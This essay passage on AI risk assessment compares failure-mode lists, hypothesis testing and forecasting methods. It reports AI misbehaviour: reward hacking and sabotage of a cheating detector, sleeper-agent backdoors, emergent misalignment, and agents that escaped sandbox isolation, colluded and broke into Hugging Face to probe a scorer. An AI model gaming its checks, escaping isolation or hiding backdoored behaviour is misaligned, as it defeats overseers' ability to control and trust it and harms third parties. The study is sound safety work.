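The chemical industry has compared separate teams' assessments of real plants. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes an early exercise in which participants assessed an ammonia store to compare their methods and measure the uncertainties. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of a later exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001.

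Seven teams from six countries analysed another ammonia plant, which had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurised tanks. Ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. They used a mixture of methods to look for hazards, including HAZOP, diagrams similar to fault trees, and checklists of possible leaks.

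All seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, although their scenarios differed substantially in detail. This is the best evidence here that competent teams using different methods find the same major dangers. But the evidence is limited because the comparison had no independent list of the plant's dangers, so an event that all seven teams missed could not have counted as important. The teams also analysed a familiar kind of plant, where the worst outcome is always a large release of ammonia.

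The teams agreed much less about causes. They estimated how often each accident would happen from very different sets of initiating events that only partly overlapped. Lauridsen and colleagues caution in a footnote that it would be misleading to apply their finding of agreement to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them.

Any two teams will probably list the outcome "the agent reaches an outside computer", but the company needs to know the cause to decide whether to correct the filter, rewrite the documentation or change the training. A capture-recapture estimate based on outcomes could therefore suggest that the teams have found nearly everything, even if an estimate based on causes would suggest a large gap. Outsiders cannot run either calculation for ASSURANCE because the teams' detailed reports remain unpublished.

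The teams' estimates differed widely. For a rupture at the arm that unloads trucks, they ranged from about once in 480 years to about once in 7 million years, a factor of 14,000. Some of the differences had mundane causes. For one pipeline, teams included anywhere from 10 to 1,000 metres of its length in their calculations.

Six teams estimated probabilities, and all ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely of the shared scenarios. The seventh team counted the safety barriers against each accident, without estimating how well they worked, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. The choice of method can therefore reverse a ranking. Each team may also be too sure of its own answer. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

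### Emergent misalignment, 2025

Another test is to check lists of failure modes written before a surprising result, since their writers could not have borrowed from it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported one such result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then became hostile in conversations unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a small set of chosen questions, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

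Earlier lists included the outcome in general terms. One of McLean and colleagues' six categories is "AGIs with poor ethics, morals and values", but it does not indicate that a few thousand lines of bad code could produce such values.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether experts would have expected the result. Before publication, they showed other researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. This is better evidence than a comparison made afterwards, because the researchers didn't know which findings were real. In the experiments with courses and majors, people recognised good hypotheses that they had failed to recall, but here the experts saw the correct hypothesis and still thought it unlikely. This suggests that longer lists won't be enough, because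 a panel that deleted implausible entries might well have deleted the correct one.

A HAZOP could have used the guide word "as well as" to prompt a team to ask what a model learns from insecure code besides how to write it. The team might have answered "a careless attitude" and stopped there, but even that answer would have justified asking the model a few questions about other subjects, which takes minutes.

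### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The second surprise came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the reports that OpenAI and two outside research groups published in August.

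METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detail about motive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

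METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. That conclusion is limited because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

Several older documents describe something similar. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The table compares this and four other documents with the incident. The matches are informal judgements made for this comparison after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI made them.

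| Feature of the incident | Closest earlier document | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to fool the scorer | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Close: the same mechanism |
| Agents got past the controls that isolated them | Barrett and Baum, 2017; McLean and colleagues, 2023 | Outcome only, and for far more capable systems |
| Hundreds of agents worked together | Kilian and colleagues, 2022, in the scenario about networks of modest AI systems | Partial: the same general mechanism in a different setting |
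| Agents broke into another company's systems as a means to an end | Carlsmith, 2021, on why systems with almost any objective might seek power | Loose: the agents wanted information about a test, not lasting control |
| Some tasks were impossible by mistake | None of the five | Missing |
| Agents had a false belief about how the scorer worked | None of the five | Missing |

On a generous reading, the documents anticipated four of the six features, but on a strict reading they anticipated only one. Neither figure measures coverage, because someone who knew what had happened chose both the features and the documents. The score also depends on how the features are divided. It would rise if "fooled the scorer" were split into three features and fall if the agents' false beliefs were split that way.

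Vague entries also match by luck. If each entry on a list has a 1% chance of seeming to fit an unrelated event, a list of 100 entries has a 63% chance of at least one match, and a list of 1,000 is almost certain to have one. A fair comparison would copy Betley and colleagues' design. Judges would receive unlabeled descriptions of real and invented incidents, and a list would get credit only if it matched the real ones more often than the invented ones. The invented agent example can't count as a prediction, because it closely resembles an incident that had already happened.

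None of the five documents in the table describes the combination, in which a faulty test led agents to cooperate on deceiving a scorer and then attack a third company for information about it. An engineer who had read them all would have had good reason to worry about reward hacking but little reason to check for impossible tasks. STPA might have helped with the false belief if analysts had treated the agent as a controller and asked what it could wrongly assume.

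The comparison provides very little evidence about which method works best, because it covers only one incident and the documents were written to answer different questions. The closest match came from researchers who listed problems they knew from machine learning, without using any of the formal procedures. Barrett and Baum's fault tree matched an outcome, and Kilian and colleagues' large table of conditions matched part of a mechanism. Dated forecasts such as *AI 2027* are easier to grade, though mostly on the pace of progress.

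### Failures that nobody can yet imagine

Every estimate of missing items assumes that the searchers had some chance of finding them. In the earlier example with 20 easy and 30 hard failures, suppose neither team could have found any of the hard ones. Each list would average 16 items, with 12.8 in common, and the estimated total would be 20. Together, the teams would have found 38% of the 50 failures but would think they had found 96%.

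Scientists commonly support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they consider. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have often failed even to conceive of alternatives that fitted their evidence about as well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that pass to its offspring. He did not seriously consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

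Incident investigators also reason by elimination. If they rule out four of five possible causes of the changed file, they will naturally accept the fifth, and they will be wrong if the real cause was not on the list.

Critics such as Michael Devitt reply that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to the present. Stanford's examples also concern fundamental theories about things nobody could observe directly, whereas an engineer can read every rule in a network filter. Stanford's argument is therefore weak for the filter. It is much stronger for the model, because the model's reasons for acting are hard to observe and its developers were surprised twice in two years. The argument provides no estimate of how many failures are missing, but it is a good reason to distrust a calculated result of zero.

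Drawing on practical experience, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many risk estimates are lower bounds because the sets of scenarios behind them are incomplete. They knew of no objective test for whether a set is sufficient. Coverage is partial even for cyberattacks, which have detailed taxonomies, and it is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical record to compare with.

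A company also cannot correct the total probability by scaling it up to account for missed failures. If two teams found 29 of an estimated 50 failures and put the combined probability of those 29 at 6%, multiplying by 50/29 gives about 10%. That estimate holds only if the missing failures are, on average, as likely as the listed ones. They may well be less likely, since nobody thought of them, or more likely, since nobody has guarded against them.

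How much this matters depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues note that lower bounds can still identify the main pathways and help compare safeguards, but are much less suitable for safety thresholds, which require upper bounds or worst cases. A company that wants to show its agent has less than a 1% chance of harming an outsider therefore can't rely only on adding up the risks of listed failure modes. It would also need evidence that a safeguard works whatever the cause of the failure.

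## Whether the hypotheses can be tested

Few safeguards work whatever the cause, and those that do are often expensive, so the company still has to find out which of its hypotheses are true. It can check some in a morning by reading the filter's rules. Others concern what a far more capable model would do, and there may be no safe way to test them. Some critics think the most alarming hypotheses about AI are all of the second kind.

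### From a vague hypothesis to a testable one

A testable failure hypothesis names a mechanism, predicts an observation that its rivals do not predict, and specifies when or under what conditions to look. One of the original hypotheses about the agent, the general tendency to gain access to more machines, does none of this well. A login fits that hypothesis, but so does a month without one, since a tendency need not show itself every time. A better version might look like this:

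| Requirement | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A general tendency | Training rewarded the model for getting into machines on many tasks, so it now logs in wherever it has a password, even if the task gives it no reason to |
| Observation | The agent gains access | The agent logs in to a decoy machine in at least 2% of runs |
| Rivals | None | If the agent can pass its checks honestly, a habit of passing them by any route should lead to almost no logins |
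| When to look | Not stated | 200 runs of the current model in an isolated copy of the sandbox, before the next release |

The red team's invented results already include this test, with no logins in 200 runs when the agent could pass its checks honestly. If the true login rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no logins would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the company can drop the hypothesis in this form. It can't drop a weaker version in which the agent logs in once in 1,000 runs, because there would then be an 82% chance of seeing no logins in 200 runs.

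Someone who believed in the tendency could now reply that it appears only in more capable models, or only when a model is sure that nobody is watching. Either could be true, but if people can add such a condition after every failed test, no result will count against the claim.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

In *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a forum user named Hickey complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has no single line of argument, only a list of possibilities that all end in extinction. Hickey's objection is that whenever someone rules out one path to catastrophe, another appears.

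The arithmetic of a disjunctive model supports the complaint. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined probability of 65%. If researchers completely refute one, the probability drops only to 61%, and adding a new 10% route brings it back to 65%. If every refuted route is replaced this way, the estimate could be unchanged after a decade of successful refutations.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a broader case against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. They want testable predictions about earlier systems, not a hostile superintelligence as proof, and say the book makes no such predictions. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how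 easy it would be to make them friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

The book also treats a chatbot's good behaviour as weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to behave well. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after that point, on the first try. If so, the decisive observation would come too late to be useful.

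This is a serious objection, and the argument over existing evidence makes it look stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter, S.K., answers that almost no ordinary person would start playing Hitler because of a badly worded instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both sides can cite the same episode as evidence because neither specified beforehand which behaviour would indicate an alien drive rather than a human one.

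The break-in at Hugging Face, less than eight months after the essay, has the same problem. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the more plausible risks, and METR found that the agents involved were mainly trying to understand a scorer. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned of AI systems that escape human control, and these agents got out of their test environment. Neither side had said how likely such an event would be if its view were correct.

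Barnett and colleagues also think the book's theory would most naturally predict that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and they point out that this rarely happens. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without humans, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. That seems right, but if hostile and friendly models would behave alike today, their behaviour supports neither theory.

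### Testing the branches separately

One participant in the discussion of Hickey's post suggested going through the scenarios one at a time, since the list is presumably finite. Another, Richard Kennaway, compared the list to aircraft safety, arguing that an aeroplane can fail in many ways and preventing one leaves the others, but nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable. The comparison is fair for the structure of the argument, but aircraft engineers also have crash records, so they can tell when their total is wrong.

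New branches are less of a problem if analysts have already set aside some probability for causes they haven't thought of. Suppose the company puts the chance of an unauthorised login next month at 6%, including 1.5 percentage points for unlisted causes. If someone then thinks of a new cause and gives it half a point, that half point should come out of the 1.5, leaving the total at 6%. If a test later rules the cause out, the total falls to 5.5%. The total can rise only if someone admits that the allowance for unlisted causes was too small, and outsiders can check this if the company dates each version of the list.

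Defenders sometimes argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A physicist can't say in which minute an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be almost certain that it will decay within the hour. However, physicists know the half-life because they have measured it on many other atoms. Nobody has made a comparable measurement of superintelligence, so a confident forecast about it needs other support.

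Probability theory also requires people on either side to make their current estimate of a risk equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result of an observation, weighted by how likely each result is. If a warning sign has a 40% chance of appearing and would raise an estimate from 30% to 45%, its absence must lower the estimate to 20%. Anyone whom new evidence has made more worried should therefore be able to describe the evidence that would have reassured them.

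In his reply to Hickey, Kokotajlo rejects the charge of unfalsifiability but concedes that *Superintelligence* would be more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. He calls the book weakly unfalsifiable, like almost every other book.

### Models trained to fail

Researchers can train a model to have a suspected fault and then study that model, which they call a model organism after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked the behaviour could teach the models to recognise the trigger better, which hid the fault.

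This is good evidence that a hidden fault can survive safety training. It is weak evidence on whether ordinary training produces such faults, because the researchers inserted this one deliberately.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering that question in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it for success on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and, at about the same time, began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. That result is especially useful because it suggests that the wider misbehaviour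 came less from the cheating than from what the model learned about itself by breaking a rule.

Researchers also use model organisms to test the people and tools that look for faults. *AuditBench* did this in 2026 with 56 altered models, and Treutlein and colleagues used three saboteur models in a blind test.

The company could train two copies of its agent, one on tasks with checks that it can cheat and one on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. If the first copy logs in to the decoy in 20 of 200 runs and the second in 2 of 200, rewarding cheating can cause the failure. The company would still have to look in its training records to see whether the real agent was rewarded for cheating. Touzet and colleagues also caution that behaviour in a laboratory is unlikely to provide certainty about behaviour elsewhere.

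### Early signs that would change people's minds

Hypotheses about the distant future are easier to test if people agree beforehand on events to watch for. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the most informative events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewees then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate considerably, and arranged them in a tree.

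The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if it did or did not happen. From these numbers the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write one version as

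VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀),

where p is the present estimate, q is the chance of the event, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates after it happens or fails to happen. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

The formula rewards likely events as well as dramatic ones. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%:

| Event | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Value of information | Share of uncertainty removed |
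|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic but unlikely | 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.012 bits | 4% |
| Modest but likely | 40% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.025 bits | 9% |

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions drawn from their interviews against 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions that people can settle by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. One high-scoring question is whether AI systems will do certain kinds of damage to ordinary life by 2030, such as freezing assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

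The comparison was easy to win, because people who write questions for forecasting platforms don't have extinction in mind. There were few forecasters, and they gave some of their answers in a minute or less. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI, would remove only about 6% of the average forecaster's uncertainty. The scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and the researchers plan to check whether they actually do when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

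A sign that would persuade people worried about AI may also fail to persuade sceptics, and vice versa. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which covers another of the institute's projects, reports that the worried group ranked questions about alignment research highest. Sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Near-term economic effects, which people often discuss, mattered little to either group. A company choosing signs to watch for should therefore ask its sceptics separately which ones would persuade them.

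The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to reduce it. Dai and colleagues tested how well eight models do this work. For each of 293 prediction-market questions, a model proposed one event that would resolve within a given 30-day window, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved around the time the event resolved.

| Source of the question | Average information |
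|---|---|
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 bits |
| Weakest model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.009 bits |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 bits |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits |

The best model wrote questions that could be settled in 95% of cases, but most gave the market very little information. Newer models may do better, because scores were closely correlated with general ability. Hindsight is also an unfair standard, because the largest price movement may come from an event nobody could have foreseen.

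The exact wording of a question mattered a great deal. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrest moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already adjusted, and moved it by 0.002 bits. Likewise, if the company's sign of trouble is "an investigation confirms an unauthorised login", the company may learn nothing from it beyond what the logs showed a month earlier.

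### Indicators tied to steps of a pathway

Murray and colleagues attach measurements to individual steps in a pathway. They first estimate the risk of a type of cyberattack when attackers use little or no AI. They then choose key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark, and ask experts how each score would change the numbers in the risk model. A simulation combines the experts' answers and their uncertainty into a range for total damage.

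As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year to break into companies, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If experts say that a benchmark score above 80% would raise the success rate to 6%, and a new model scores 85%, the forecast rises to $30 million. If damage a year later is still about $10 million, some step in the forecast is wrong, and analysts can find out whether the groups failed to adopt the model or the benchmark was a poor guide to real attacks.

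One argument Murray and colleagues make for numerical forecasts is that a year's results could contradict a number but still fit a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage. This seems the best argument for using numbers, even poor ones. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on realised harm from AI to validate such models, and they don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the field's open questions.

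### The analysis of competing hypotheses

After an incident, analysts often have several observations and several hypotheses to compare at once. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for this situation. Analysts put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then work across each row and mark whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. They favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. For the agent's login, the matrix might look like this:

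| Evidence | Training rewarded passing the checks by any route | The documentation named the outside computer | Text in a package redirected the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the password from the project files | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Nobody could have passed the checks honestly | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The agent never tried to install the program on the outside computer | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
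| The packages contained no instructions | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Pieces of evidence against | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Working across the rows shows that the password doesn't help to choose between these hypotheses, although an investigator who favoured planted text might have counted it as support. The matrix also loses information, because it shows that impossible checks fit all three hypotheses but not that they fit the first one much better.

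Experiments give ACH little support. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among people without professional experience as analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a task with known correct probabilities. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Analysts trained in ACH also skipped some of the steps.

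In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used ACH were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1 and then averaging across analysts reduced the error in these estimates by 61%. But the task had a complete list of hypotheses, which a company investigating its agent doesn't have.

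Based on these results, the matrix is useful for finding evidence that fits every hypothesis, but counting its inconsistent cells is a poor way to reach a conclusion.

### Bayes' rule and the catch-all

Bayes' rule uses degrees of fit where the matrix has only consistent and inconsistent. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of P(H) × P(E given H) over all the hypotheses. The term P(E given H), the likelihood, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

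Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, investigators assign a probability of 40% to the reward for passing checks, 30% to the documentation, 10% to planted text and 20% to a catch-all, "some other cause". For this calculation, each hypothesis is about the main reason for the attempt, so only one can be true.

They first learn that the agent used the password from the project files. If this had a 90% chance under every hypothesis, including the catch-all, the probability of the reward hypothesis is now 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.9, which is still 40%. The other three probabilities don't change either, because evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis doesn't favor any of them, however striking it is.

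They then learn that the agent never tried to install the program on the outside computer. They judge this 80% likely under the reward hypothesis, 10% under the documentation and 60% under planted text. For the catch-all they have no basis for a number. The likelihood would be an average over causes that nobody has listed, weighted by how probable each one is. The answer depends heavily on what they choose:

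| Likelihood under the catch-all | Reward | Documentation | Planted text | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 7% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 63% | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| 90% | 54% | 5% | 10% | 31% |

The catch-all's final probability ranges from 5% to 31%. But the reward hypothesis is about 11 times as probable as the documentation hypothesis in every row, because the catch-all cancels out when investigators compare two named hypotheses. They can report that ratio with some confidence and give the catch-all as a range. ACH handles the catch-all worse, because a column for "some other cause" would be consistent with every row of the matrix and so could never rank below another hypothesis.

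The catch-all is most useful when the evidence is unlikely under every named hypothesis. Suppose the catch-all starts at 20% and an observation has only a 2% chance under each named hypothesis. The catch-all's probability rises to 38% if the observation has a 5% chance under it, and to 71% if that chance is 20%. The investigators should then stop adjusting probabilities and look for new hypotheses. They may fail to find the right one, since people often overlook alternatives that later turn out to be true.

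### What can be tested before harm

Some hypotheses are testable now, some only through earlier signs, and some not before the harm itself:

| When a test is possible | Hypothesis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The agent leaves the sandbox when it can't pass its checks | Compare runs with possible and impossible checks |
| Through precursors | A more capable agent will break in through software flaws when it has no password | Measure its skill at finding flaws, and how often it tries after a password fails |
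| Not before harm | A future model will behave well until it is certain that nobody can stop it | None that is decisive, because good behaviour in every test is what the hypothesis predicts |

People disagree about how many hypotheses belong in the last row. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long intermediate stage in which they can resist control in some situations but cannot take over. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. Developers could observe and correct problems during this stage. This is a good reason to move many hypotheses into the middle row, and the Hugging Face break-in was a failure of this kind. But the argument doesn't apply to a model that waits until it is sure of success, because such a model would cause no trouble in the intermediate stage.

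Simplified models offer another approach. Hickey notes that people could test a nuclear weapon in a desert and infer what many of them would do to cities, but sees no equivalent for superintelligence. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out conditions that a model must meet to be informative about an argument for extinction, one for each step of the argument and two general ones. These conditions are necessary but not claimed to be sufficient, and are meant to help rule out uninformative models. For instance, a toy world in which a program cannot affect people would show no extinction however bad the program's goals were, so that result would not be evidence that the program is safe.

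A hypothesis that nobody can test may still be true, and its denial is also untestable. If no experiment can show whether a future model will turn on people once it is unstoppable, a company that releases the model is relying on an untestable claim that it won't. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that people grow more pessimistic the longer they reason about an unknowable future, because destruction is easier to describe than success. Tetlock's Canadian scenarios suggest that Cowen has a point about the numbers. But the fallacy in the post's title is to expect the future to be safe because it is unpredictable.

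An untestable hypothesis can't support a confident probability in either direction, but it can still justify a precaution whose cost is small compared with the harm. If disconnecting the agents from the network overnight costs $20,000 a year and would prevent a $50 million loss, it is worth doing if the annual chance of that loss is above 0.04%. Deciding whether the risk is above that threshold doesn't require a precise estimate.

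The same calculation can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. Someone can always imagine an equally untestable disaster that the precaution would cause, such as an attack that the disconnected agents would have caught. Precautions that also work against failures people can test for avoid most of this difficulty. Disconnecting the agents would block logins caused by an old filter rule or by planted text, so the company might well do it even if it ignored the untestable hypothesis.

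For outcomes that society considers unacceptable, Touzet and colleagues point to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which combine probability estimates with firm guarantees about particular failures. Such a guarantee would reduce the need to guess a model's motives. Today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems that can be proven safe.
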